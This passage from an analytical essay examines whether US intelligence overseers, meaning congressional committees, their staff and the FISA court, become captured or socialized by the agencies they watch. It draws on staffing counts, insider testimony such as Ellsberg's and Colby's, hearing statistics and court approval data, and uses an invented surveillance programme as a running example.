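US committees control their own hiring, and they often hire from the agencies. *Spooks on the Hill* (Johnson and Wieder 2017), written for the newspaper group McClatchy, examined the careers of professional staff who had served on the two intelligence committees since 2001. More than 50 of 132 Senate staff and nearly 50 of 135 House staff had intelligence backgrounds, including nine people who had worked for both committees. More than 40 of the former intelligence employees came from the CIA.

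These are minimum figures, because the reporters relied mainly on online profiles and public records and could not establish the background of dozens of staff. Former committee employees gave higher estimates, ranging from half their colleagues to "all but a couple". Most of the people the reporters identified seem to have resigned from their agencies before joining a committee. The CIA said it did not allow current employees to serve on either committee's staff.

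Mieke Eoyang, a lawyer who worked for the House committee and had no agency background, explained why such experience is useful. She compared questioning officials to "a game of 20 questions", because they answer only what a member asks precisely. An official may deny doing something "under that authority" while the agency does it under another. A former agency employee would know how to word the question and whom to call.

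But Eoyang also worried about colleagues who had favourite programmes and contractors, and about the agencies rehiring staff who left the committee. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the committees had become "cheerleaders" for the agencies. Fred Fleitz, another former CIA analyst, had left the agency years earlier and was working for the House committee in 2009 when, he recalled, a CIA official pressed him to accept the agency's view of Iran's nuclear programme. Fleitz was appalled but still believed that the system generally worked.

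The count is compatible with both accounts because it shows only where people came from, not how they did their jobs. To choose between them, a researcher would have to compare how former CIA employees and other staff handled similar CIA files, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Daniel Jones, who led the Senate study of CIA interrogation, had worked for the FBI, so an intelligence background does not rule out tough oversight. But he was investigating a different agency, and FBI agents had objected to the CIA's methods.

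### Clearance as a lever

Congressional aides, unlike members of Congress, can lose access to secrets, and the courts offer them little help. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him. A lower court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could examine whether the denial was justified. The Supreme Court disagreed by 5 votes to 3, ruling that the board could check only whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

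The Court reasoned that outsiders are poorly placed to predict who might mishandle secrets. It left Congress free to provide for more review, and several lower courts have since heard claims that revoking a clearance violated the Constitution. But an ordinary claim that the agency was mistaken will usually fail.

Suppose one of the senator's committee aides understands Tidewrack well enough to know what to ask, and requests its raw logs. A month later, officials suspend the aide's clearance, citing a relative abroad. The senator keeps the seat but loses the aide's help, and has no reliable way to find out whether the officials' concern is genuine or they are punishing the request.

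Since 2025 the president has used this power openly. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, most of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of emails attributed to Joe Biden's son. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Trump had ordered the clearances of 37 more people revoked. Most of the 37 had no part in oversight, but one was a national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat whom Trump had often attacked.

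Trump also withdrew the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. In December 2025 a federal judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to restore it while Zaid's lawsuit continued. Ali found that the government had probably punished Zaid for representing its opponents, and had skipped the individual assessment that *Egan* protects from review. This reasoning would be less helpful to an aide whose file contained a plausible security concern.

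### Removals since 2025

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. They included the Defense Department's inspector general, whose work covers the National Security Agency and other military intelligence agencies. The president may remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed explanation, and Trump gave neither. Eight of those dismissed sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

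Most of the dismissed inspectors did not oversee intelligence agencies, so the episode is weak evidence that spy agencies were removing their critics. An earlier case shows a president's own interest more clearly. In 2020 Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The complaint had helped lead to Trump's first impeachment.

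Also in January 2025, Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines whether counterterrorism programmes adequately protect privacy. That left only one member, a Republican, which was too few for a quorum. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May, Judge Reggie Walton declared their dismissals void, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. The law creating the board does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members, but Walton inferred a limit from the purpose and design of the board, which his *Memorandum Opinion* describes as an "independent, nonpartisan board of experts".

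In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's ruling during the government's appeal, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court then put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision on the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

The Court decided the case on 29 June 2026, holding by 6 votes to 3 that Congress could not stop the president from removing a trade commissioner without cause. The majority reasoned that executive power belongs to the president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The trade commission issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

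The privacy board does none of those things. It studies the government's programmes and writes reports, so its former members can argue that it exercises no executive power. The government can reply that the board is part of the executive branch and that Congress never expressly protected its members. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to side with the board. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals panel was considering the removal of members of two small government boards.

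The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to the Supreme Court's decision by requiring a quorum before an agency may act. If the president fired members, the Senate could then refuse to confirm replacements, leaving the agency unable to act. This might restrain a president who wants a regulator to act, but it would backfire for an oversight board, because a president who wants the board to do nothing could fire enough members to deny it a quorum.

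The agencies may have benefited from the privacy board's paralysis. In 2023, the three Democrats Trump later dismissed had formed the majority that recommended requiring a court's approval before officials read Americans' messages found by searching a large surveillance database. But there is no public evidence that the agencies asked for the dismissals. Trump has also removed dozens of officials from commissions unconnected with intelligence, so the dismissals look more like a president extending control over the executive branch than like capture.

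Party leaders can remove even an overseer who supports the agencies, and the agencies have no vote in the decision. In January 2025 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House intelligence committee. Turner was one of the agencies' strongest defenders in Congress. He had championed their surveillance powers and supported aid to Ukraine. He said that Johnson had cited concerns from Trump's circle, but Johnson denied that Trump was behind the decision.

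## What insiders say about socialization inside compartments

Mike Turner may have lost his committee chairmanship because he supported the agencies, so his support was probably sincere. An overseer can come to support an agency by studying its work and finding it sound. Some insiders say this can also happen through socialization, in which newcomers to a group take on its habits and loyalties. They call this co-optation or "going native".

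### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968 Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Nixon's national security adviser, consulted Daniel Ellsberg about the Vietnam War. Ellsberg had worked on the war for the Pentagon and for RAND, a research organisation that did classified work. He expected Kissinger to receive fifteen or twenty special clearances above Top Secret, and warned him how the clearances would affect him. Ellsberg recounts the warning in his memoir *Secrets* (2002), and Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* reprints it.

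Kissinger would first feel elated at how much there was to read. Almost at once he would also feel like a fool for having criticised presidents' decisions for years without knowing any of it, and that feeling would last about two weeks. Then he would get used to the daily secret reports, forget that he had ever lacked them, and decide that everyone without them was a fool.

Daniel Ellsberg told Henry Kissinger that it would take him two or three years to learn that the secret reports were often wrong and could mislead him as badly as a newspaper. Until then, Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. He would listen to an expert and wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said that people find this question so exhausting that they stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they come to treat outsiders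 as people to manipulate. He warned that Kissinger risked becoming "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people, however experienced they were.

Ellsberg based this account on himself, his colleagues and his superiors, all of them officials or consultants. An official reads secret reports every day among others who read them too. A senator overseeing an agency may spend only a few hours a week in a secure room and the rest with voters and colleagues who have no access. The senator's job is also to doubt officials. Both differences should make senators slower to develop contempt for outsiders.

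The senator's committee staff are more like Ellsberg's officials, because they work with secret material every day. They are also influential. Mary Sturtevant, the Senate staffer whose 1992 account FAS quoted, wrote that a handful of budget staff produced most of the detailed recommendations that members then decided on.

Contempt for outsiders is also different from loyalty to an agency. A senator could think newspaper columnists ignorant and still be hard on the CIA. Ellsberg's process would favour the agency only if most of the people the senator still listened to worked there, as they would in the case of Tidewrack, the invented router programme.

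Ellsberg later applied the idea to Congress. In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, he called the intelligence committees "largely coopted" and compared the meaning of their secrecy agreements to the Mafia's code of silence. He gave no examples of members or staff this had happened to, so better evidence has to come from people who worked with the committees.

### The subcommittees that watched the CIA before 1975

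Before 1975, the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees each had a small, handpicked subcommittee for the CIA. Years sometimes passed without a hearing on the agency's budget, according to Snider's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*. In 1968 the CIA recorded only eight briefings to the four committees combined. Richard Russell, who dominated CIA oversight in the Senate, wrote in 1956 that Congress had to take some CIA matters "on faith". In 1973 the agency's director offered to tell John Stennis, another leading overseer, about a major operation. Stennis replied, "I don't want to know", according to the official history *Church Committee Created*.

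These men are weak evidence for Ellsberg's account because they trusted the CIA without learning many of its secrets. But they enjoyed the prestige of access. Snider describes an "aura" around members, who could defend a position by telling colleagues, "if you knew what I know." They also kept others out. In the early 1960s Russell refused to let even one or two members of the Foreign Relations Committee sit in. He invited its chair, J. William Fulbright, in 1966, but Fulbright went once or twice and complained that the CIA never revealed anything significant. Snider attributes this exclusiveness to the chairs' wish to protect their own power, a motive they could have had without any affection for the agency.

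David Barrett's archival history of the period, *The CIA and Congress*, complicates the picture of lax oversight. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Barrett found that only a few leaders knew the agency's work in detail, but Congress was still a firm taskmaster.

Lucien Nedzi is a better example of an overseer who changed after gaining access. He was a liberal Democrat who had opposed the Vietnam War, and from 1971 he chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the CIA. In 1973 the agency collected its employees' reports of activities that might have broken its charter, a file later known as the "Family Jewels". William Colby, who was about to become director, took the file to Congress. *Reflections of DCI Colby and Helms on the CIA's "Time of Troubles"*, edited by Nicholas Dujmovic, includes a 1988 interview in which Colby described the meetings.

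Nedzi went through the file in great detail and asked why the CIA did not publish it and get the "catharsis" over with. Colby told him the press would sensationalise it. "And I talked him out of it," Colby recalled. Nedzi asked whether anything like what the file described was still going on, and Colby assured him it was not.

In early 1975 the House put Nedzi in charge of its new investigation of the agencies. That June, the New York Times revealed that he had known about the file for nearly two years. His fellow Democrats revolted, and he resigned as chair. Haines (1998), in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*, reports that one of them, Michael Harrington, thought Nedzi's years on the subcommittee had "co-opted" him and asked, "How could he investigate himself?"

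Nedzi had wanted the abuses made public until a CIA official persuaded him otherwise, and he then shared responsibility for the silence. He may have been right to stay silent, since Colby had promised the abuses were over and had written orders against repeating them. Nedzi had investigated the CIA's role in Watergate thoroughly, so he was not simply negligent. The House voted 290 to 64 to reject his resignation, which suggests most members did not share Harrington's view.

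### Going native on the modern committees

Mieke Eoyang, the former House committee lawyer who worried about colleagues with favourite programmes, described the problem to Johnson and Wieder as "going native, clientitis, whatever you want to call it." They also found that new legislators with little background in national security often rely heavily on staff who used to work for the agencies. Those staff could pass the agencies' outlook on to the legislators.

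Lee Hamilton, a former chair of the House committee, described how the agencies treated overseers: "give them a nice dinner, court them, seduce them". Loch Johnson, a former aide to Frank Church, quoted Hamilton in *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), and compared overseers who adopt an agency's outlook to ambassadors who adopt that of the country where they live. But Johnson thought this a smaller problem than many members' belief that Congress should defer to the president on national security. He had seen some staff who could not criticise their former agencies, but just as often staff who could tell when former colleagues were misleading Congress.

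A former deputy staff director of the Senate committee described closeness to the agencies as a success. Writing in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, the former official praised the committee's work in the 1980s, when most of its staff had come from the agencies. The essay counts as an advantage the committee's ability to "act as their defender" when the press criticised an agency, by rebutting the latest alleged scandal. Such rebuttals are useful when the allegation is false, but an outsider would need to know how often the committee investigated before issuing one, and the essay gives no figures.

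When Congress created the permanent committees, it tried to prevent such closeness by limiting members to eight years. Johnson reported a growing view that the limit did more harm than good, because members had to leave once they had become expert. Wyche Fowler, a former overseer, still preferred "people with fresh eyes". If Ellsberg was right that contempt for outsiders sets in within weeks, eight years is far too long to prevent it. The limit makes more sense as a safeguard against slow-growing friendships.

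### Johnson's four types

The Cato Institute reports that Johnson spent 13 years interviewing more than 500 intelligence officers. Johnson sorts members of Congress who oversee intelligence into four types. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick, 2018), a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*, gives an example of each.

"Ostriches" prefer not to look, and they leave decisions to the executive branch, as Barry Goldwater did in his early years on the Senate committee. "Cheerleaders" promote the agencies to the public and support generous budgets. Newt Gingrich, later Speaker of the House, was one. "Lemon-suckers" persistently find fault, as Senator Daniel Moynihan did. "Guardians" try to balance support with criticism, and Johnson's model guardian is Hamilton. In *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975*, Johnson (2008) judged that a majority of overseers had been cheerleaders.

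That majority would be strong evidence of socialization if most of its members had arrived as sceptics. But the types describe how members behave, not why. Some members join an intelligence committee because they already admire the agencies. Porter Goss had worked for the CIA long before he chaired the House committee. Johnson noticed that Goss moved from critic to advocate when a Republican replaced a Democrat in the White House, which looks more like partisanship than socialization.

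Even a guardian such as Hamilton can be too trusting. In the mid-1980s, White House staff who were secretly running the arms operation behind the Iran-Contra affair told him that the rumours about it were false, and at first he believed them. Johnson advised later overseers to put such witnesses under oath and then check the rumours anyway.

### How a compartment could change a newcomer

The testimony suggests how an overseer could change without being offered a bribe. Suppose the agency admits one of the senator's committee aides to Tidewrack.

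The aide promises to keep a secret before learning what it is, and so cannot weigh the promise against other duties. Ellsberg says that people see such an offer as an honour because a respected group considers them trustworthy. He signed many of these agreements, and thinks he would probably have signed the early ones even if they had openly required silence about crimes.

Once the aide knows about the router flaw, a careless remark could ruin the programme, so the aide and the officials now have the same secret to protect. If the aide raises no objection and the public later learns of the programme, the aide also shares the blame, as Nedzi discovered. That risk could make a cautious aide more demanding, but it also gives a less cautious one a reason to hope nobody finds out.

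Diligent overseers have the most meetings with the people who do the work. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House committee from 2011 to 2015, told Usowski and Moore (2018), in *Overseeing the Intelligence Community*, that he decided at the beginning that he "was going to learn" and spent a large amount of time with people who did specific jobs. Such meetings teach an overseer what to ask, but they can also inspire awe. During the 1975 investigations, Colby brought along an assistant who had been in Stanleyville, in the Congo, when rebels entered the house where he was. The room went still as the man told his story. Colby said he did this deliberately to show the investigators that there were "some very special people" at the CIA. Colby's statement is direct evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require, although his aim was to defend the agency and the story was presumably true.

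By now the aide has a clearance and working relationships to lose. Ellsberg wrote that losing a clearance amounts to "social death" for people whose working lives depend on having one. In 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. For at least fifteen years after his trial ended in 1973, nearly all his former colleagues refused to be in a room with him. An aide who only asks hard questions would face nothing that severe, but might find officials less helpful. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay points out that a staff of about thirty could not oversee agencies with tens of thousands of employees without the agencies' cooperation, which the staff had to earn.

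Then the aide notices that Tidewrack is collecting far more American messages than the agency forecast. The aide may ask only people on the list whether this is as bad as it looks. A colleague who has known the figure for years says it is normal, and the aide puts the worry down to inexperience. Ellsberg's officials had stopped listening to outsiders but could still talk to them, whereas the aide cannot raise this subject with outsiders at all.

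Kwak's three channels of identity, status and relationships all appear in this sequence. Insiders have described each part, but none has described an overseer going through all of it, so the full sequence is an inference.

### Overseers who became more critical

Access does not always soften overseers, and several members became tougher over time. Edward Boland, the first chair of the House committee, at first tried to restrain younger colleagues who wanted tougher oversight, but later sponsored a ban on spending for the Reagan administration's covert operations in Nicaragua. Goldwater opposed close oversight until William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, misled him about those operations. Bob Graham became more combative in 2002, when the George W. Bush administration obstructed his inquiry into the September 11 attacks.

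Richard Shelby's motive for oversight was more personal. A senior staffer told Johnson that Shelby "didn't do much" in his early days on the Senate committee. Then George Tenet, the CIA's director, failed to invite him to the ceremony naming the agency's headquarters after the first President Bush, and Shelby took up oversight "with a vengeance".

According to Johnson, all four changed after a quarrel with an administration or a director, not simply because they had read more files. Their earlier mildness may therefore have depended partly on good relations, which would make it easier to reverse than Kwak expects. Party explains some of this, since Boland and Graham were Democrats facing Republican presidents, but Goldwater was a Republican who fell out with a Republican president's CIA director.

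Ron Wyden became a public critic of surveillance programmes after years of classified briefings. The Senate staff who studied the CIA's interrogations worked from records, not interviews, and they became severe critics too. Reading an agency's records may affect overseers differently from dealing with its people.

CIA officials remember some overseers as hostile. After Nedzi's committee collapsed, the House set up another under Otis Pike, and one of its Republican members told a CIA officer, "You, the CIA, are the enemy." Donald Gregg, who coordinated the agency's responses to the committee, said he would rather fight the Viet Cong than go through such an investigation again. Haines notes that Pike's staff were mostly young and had little experience of intelligence. Church's staff included former intelligence employees, and the CIA got on better with them. This fits the idea that experience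 of secret work makes people more sympathetic to the agencies. But Pike's committee lasted only about six months, too short to show whether its staff would have mellowed.

Some directors wanted tougher overseers. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, told a House committee that Congress "could have been more rigorous with me". Many intelligence officials also see Congress as "not one of us", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay. An overseer who meets that attitude has less reason to identify with those officials.

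### Memory and who agrees to speak

Ellsberg can describe how access felt to him, and Colby can explain why he brought a particular officer to a briefing. Neither could know how many overseers changed similarly, or what those people would have thought without access. Colby's account of Nedzi also comes from only one of the two men in the room, who was recalling it 15 years later.

Ellsberg published his warning more than thirty years after he gave it. He recalled thinking the speech through beforehand, which makes the gist more credible, but the long quotation in the memoir is presumably a reconstruction. By then he had broken with the government and lost most of his professional friends. That experience may have helped him see the pressures of secret work clearly or made them seem stronger than they had felt in 1968.

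Gary Hart, who was a young senator on Church's committee, spoke favourably of the CIA when its chief historian interviewed him in 2020 (Robarge, 2021, *Interview with Former US Senator Gary Hart*). Hart said that most of the committee had wanted to protect the agency and that his respect for it had since grown, adding, "This may sound like pandering, but it's genuine." He also said that his friendship with Colby and others had led him to believe that many of the agency's excesses came from the White House. That belief favours the agency, but it may be correct, since Hart had also heard many hours of testimony about who had ordered the operations.

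Nostalgia can distort memories as well. The former deputy staff director thinks the Senate committee would probably have detected the September 11 plot if it had still been the committee it was in the 1980s. Nobody can test that claim, and it comes from someone who helped run the committee.

The people who speak are also an unusual group. Some, like Ellsberg, have broken with the secret world, and others are proud of what they did in it. Serving staff seldom talk openly, and the Senate committee may silence former staff too, as Vicki Divoll found. Snider persuaded more than 50 people to talk by promising nearly all of them anonymity, which probably made them franker but prevents readers from checking what they said.

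Interviews are least likely to identify the overseers most affected by socialization, because they will sincerely say that they are better informed. An overseer who has examined the agency fairly and found it sound will say the same. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what each believed before the first briefing, ideally from notes written at the time, and whether any later change of mind came from evidence or from the people around them.

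## What counts of hearings and court decisions show

Interviews reach only the overseers who agree to talk, but hearings, bills and court orders leave records researchers can count. These counts suggest that Congress gives intelligence less attention than most other subjects. They also show that surveillance court judges approve nearly every application, though this proves less about the judges than many critics suppose.

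### How much attention Congress gives intelligence

The political scientist Amy Zegart and her co-author Julie Quinn compared oversight of intelligence with oversight of other policy fields. Zegart published the main figures in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011). She counted hearings by 15 House and Senate committees in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in all but one of those years, and they also trailed on bills, experience and staff.

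| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Oversight 91, Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year, Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Banking 161, Commerce 241 |
| Senators with ten or more years on the committee, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
| Representatives with ten or more years on the committee | 5% | Armed Services 32%, Banking 23% |
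| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Armed Services up 59%, Banking about level |

Some of these gaps have innocent causes. The Senate commerce committee covers several industries, so it receives more bills. The Senate intelligence committee has no subcommittees to hold their own hearings.

The totals also depend on who counts the hearings. The Lugar Center, which grades congressional committees on their oversight, found that the Senate intelligence committee held between 82 and 146 hearings in each two-year Congress from 2009 to 2022. For the House committee, its *House Committee on Intelligence (Permanent Select)* lists only 4 to 27 per Congress between 2009 and 2020. But PBS reported that in 2004 Porter Goss, then the House committee's chair, answered criticism from the 9/11 Commission by saying that the committee and its subcommittees had held 62 oversight hearings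 in that Congress. Goss and the Lugar Center probably treated closed and subcommittee sessions differently. The Lugar Center gives the Senate committee no grade because so many of its hearings are closed, including 85 of the 91 it held in 2019 and 2020.

Hearings are only one part of oversight. Johnson cites research by Joel Aberbach, who found that the most common method was contact between committee staff and agency personnel, which is not publicly counted. More hearings also do not guarantee better oversight. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security sent witnesses to 166 hearings and gave 2,058 briefings, a burden that Republican congressman Peter King called "disgraceful".

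Zegart's interviews were nonetheless consistent with the counts. She spoke to more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all thought that oversight was bad and getting worse.

### Why the work wins few votes

Zegart argues that members of Congress neglect intelligence because it does little to get them re-elected. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, pointed out that a seat on the committee brings a member's district no new bridges or roads. The subject takes years to learn, and members cannot tell voters what they have done with the knowledge. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate committee, said learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term.

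Interest groups also give legislators little reward for overseeing intelligence. Of 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Iowa's senators learn about farming because farmers and their lobbyists expect it, but no state has a comparable concentration of people who care about intelligence.

Ambitious senators seem to have become less interested in serving on the intelligence committee. In 1987, 73% of its members also held leading posts in the chamber, compared with 33% in 2007. One committee staffer guessed that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

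Party politics explains little of this. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Zegart wrote that Congress put less effort into intelligence than into other fields whichever party was in control, and whether or not the president's party held both chambers. Public attention seems to matter more. In 2017 and 2018, when Russian interference in the 2016 election was front-page news, the Senate committee held four public investigative hearings, after holding none in the previous eight years.

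### Whether neglect replaces capture or feeds it

Neglect, rather than the agencies, explains some weaknesses in oversight. The 9/11 Commission wanted the intelligence committees to control the agencies' money, which the appropriations committees allocate. The Senate rejected such a proposal by 73 to 24. Every member of the Senate Appropriations Committee except one opposed it, and that member also sat on the intelligence committee. The appropriators were protecting their own power and needed no persuasion from the spy agencies.

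Zegart also doubts the usual explanation that term limits on the intelligence committees exist to stop the agencies from winning members over, because the armed services committees face the same danger and have no such limits. Zegart thinks members like the limits because they can soon move to committees that do more for their voters. The Senate abolished its limit in 2005 and the House kept one, so a researcher could compare how the two intelligence committees have treated the agencies since then.

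But neglect also makes overseers easier to influence. Zegart told Henry Farrell in an interview that without outside groups to fill gaps in its knowledge, "Congress is on its own", and in another she called briefings "the heart of intelligence oversight". Members who have skipped the reading have little besides briefings to rely on. In 1996 the House committee observed that intelligence had no natural advocates among the public and could expect support only from the executive branch and from its overseers in Congress; a committee that accepts that role ends up lobbying for the agencies it oversees.

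Agencies can also take advantage of inattention elsewhere in Congress. In 2004 Jay Rockefeller told the Senate that the intelligence committee had twice voted, with support from both parties, to end a secret satellite programme he called wasteful. The appropriations committees had overruled the intelligence committee. The New York Times reported that the programme's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. Lee Hamilton testified that agencies had "frequently, continually bypassed" his House committee by going to the defence appropriators. Those appropriators were handling more than $600 billion a year, and Senator Kit Bond said the ones in the Senate usually dealt with the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

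In the satellite case, the specialist committee was neither negligent nor captured. If officials did bypass it, they won by finding legislators who had no time to argue. That would meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the overseen party act on purpose, but outsiders cannot tell whether the public was harmed without knowing what the satellites were worth.

Zegart thinks ending executive secrecy would do little for oversight, because briefings are only as good as the questions members ask. This seems too pessimistic. Without secrecy, reporters, rival contractors and campaign groups would also know about the programmes and could supply the questions. Zegart herself attributes part of interest groups' silence to classification, so secrecy causes some of the neglect of oversight.

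Hearing counts measure effort but don't show whose side an overseer takes, since a captured committee could meet every day. What overseers examine would be better evidence, and they do very little to examine the important question of whether surveillance programmes work. In *Plots, murders, and money*, Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen (2018) looked for official assessments of this in 47 documents from the two congressional committees, 30 declassified orders and opinions of the surveillance court, and papers from other American and British overseers, nearly all from 2006 to 2016. They found only two clear examples. Edward Snowden's leak prompted the privacy board to review two National Security Agency (NSA) programmes, and a complaint to a hotline prompted the Pentagon's inspector general to compare two surveillance systems.

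### A court that hears one side

The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court do not face election, and they must rule on every application the government pursues. The chief justice picks the court's 11 members from federal district judges in at least seven judicial circuits, and each serves a single term of up to seven years. They keep their lifetime posts in the ordinary courts, so an agency cannot promote or dismiss them.

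This method of selection has critics. Charlie Savage reported in the New York Times in 2013 that Republican presidents had first appointed ten of the court's 11 members to the bench. If a chief justice prefers judges who already trust the government, the court will be deferential from the start, even if no agency has won over its judges.

The court depends on the government mainly for information. For a normal order, Justice Department lawyers must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or account in question. Nobody speaks for the target. Judges also approve ordinary police wiretaps after hearing one side, but a defendant can challenge that evidence at trial, while most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn of it. Only the government can appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024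 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

The court also reviews only part of what the agencies do, because Congress gave it authority mainly over surveillance inside the United States or aimed at Americans. Tidewrack, the invented router programme, might never come before the court if the routers were abroad.

### What an approval rate measures

Between 1979 and 2012 the government reported about 34,000 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which refused about a dozen. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. In recent figures, the result depends heavily on what is counted.

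The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. The court approved all 250 that involved electronic surveillance and modified only eight of them. But these figures leave out whatever happened before the final applications were filed. The government must normally send the court a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. If judges raise questions, the government can add facts, ask for less or drop the application.

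The courts' own administrators also count drafts, and by their count the court received 257 proposed applications of the same kind in 2025. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. The denials include applications that the government withdrew after learning that the court would refuse them. The court therefore changed or refused 39% of them, although in the department's count judges appear to have agreed to almost everything.

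That 39% is also an imperfect measure of rigour. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified whether a judge redefines a target or only adds a reporting requirement. It does not count cases in which the government supplied more evidence after a judge's questions but left the proposed order unchanged. The comparable share in 2024 was 26%, and the rise could mean that judges became stricter or that the government's drafts got worse.

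One would expect a high approval rate from a strict court as well as a lax one, because lawyers who know the judges' standard will not file applications that fall short of it. The judges would approve nearly every application whether they required 75% confidence that it was sound or only 50%. Refusals would be common only while the lawyers were misjudging the standard.

### When the court had the wrong facts

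Judges can correct a weak argument in a draft but cannot easily detect a false statement. In 2009 and 2011, they found that the government had misinformed them about two of its largest programmes.

The first was the bulk collection of phone records, which the court had approved since 2006 and Snowden later exposed. Analysts were allowed to search the records only for numbers they had specific reasons to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department disclosed that an NSA system had been comparing each day's new records with a list of about 17,800 numbers. The government had told the court that every number on the list met this standard, but analysts had established such reasons for fewer than 2,000 of them.

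Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the court's approvals had rested on a "flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the records. He found that the agency had broken the rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the agency seek the court's permission for individual searches. NSA officials explained that no one there had fully understood how the system worked.

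The second case concerned Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The court reviews the government's general procedures, usually once a year, but does not approve each target. In 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA was collecting some internet messages in bundles, so one message connected with a target could bring in unrelated ones. The agency then checked a sample of about 50,000 transactions by hand. Judge John Bates concluded that it was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and he held part of the procedures unlawful. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

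Walton and Bates made no excuses for the agency, which is evidence against capture. But in both cases judges had approved the programme for more than two years on false information, and they learned that it was false only because the government told them.

### Errors in individual applications

Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, made the first thorough outside check on ordinary applications. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, agents had left out that Page had been giving the CIA information about some of his contacts with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email on that point and later pleaded guilty to a crime. The court had approved all four applications, but the Justice Department eventually conceded that at least the last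 two had lacked a sufficient basis.

Horowitz then tested whether the Page case was unusual. FBI rules require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim in a surveillance application. His auditors chose 29 applications targeting Americans or legal residents from eight field offices. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not produce the file for four of them. The auditors found unsupported or mistaken claims in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 problems each, with about 65 in the worst.

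An unsupported claim may still be true. When the Justice Department and the FBI reviewed the same 29 applications, they reported 209 errors to the court and judged only four material. In his final report in 2021, Horowitz counted more than 400 breaches of the file rules in the 29. He also found missing or incomplete files for at least 179 others, out of more than 7,000 applications. The auditors compared the claims with the files but did not search for facts that agents had left out, which was the more serious problem in the Page case.

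Apart from the altered email, most of the errors look like carelessness by people who did not expect anyone to check. They are strong evidence that the court depended on what agents chose to write, but only weak evidence that the judges had come to favour the FBI. Horowitz found the errors because he could read the FBI's files, which the judges do not normally see.

### Outside advocates since 2015

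In 2015 Congress required the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to keep a list of people from outside the government who can advise it as amicus curiae, or "friend of the court". If an application raises a new or significant question of law, the judge must appoint one or explain in a formal finding why this would be inappropriate. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide from the privacy group EPIC, adds that the court's significant legal interpretations must now become public. Lawyers without clearances can then criticise them.

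The court case over the bulk collection of phone records shows why opposing argument might help. In May 2015, after hearing from both the government and the American Civil Liberties Union, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Hearing both sides does not guarantee such a result, since the trial judge in the same case had also done so and found for the government.

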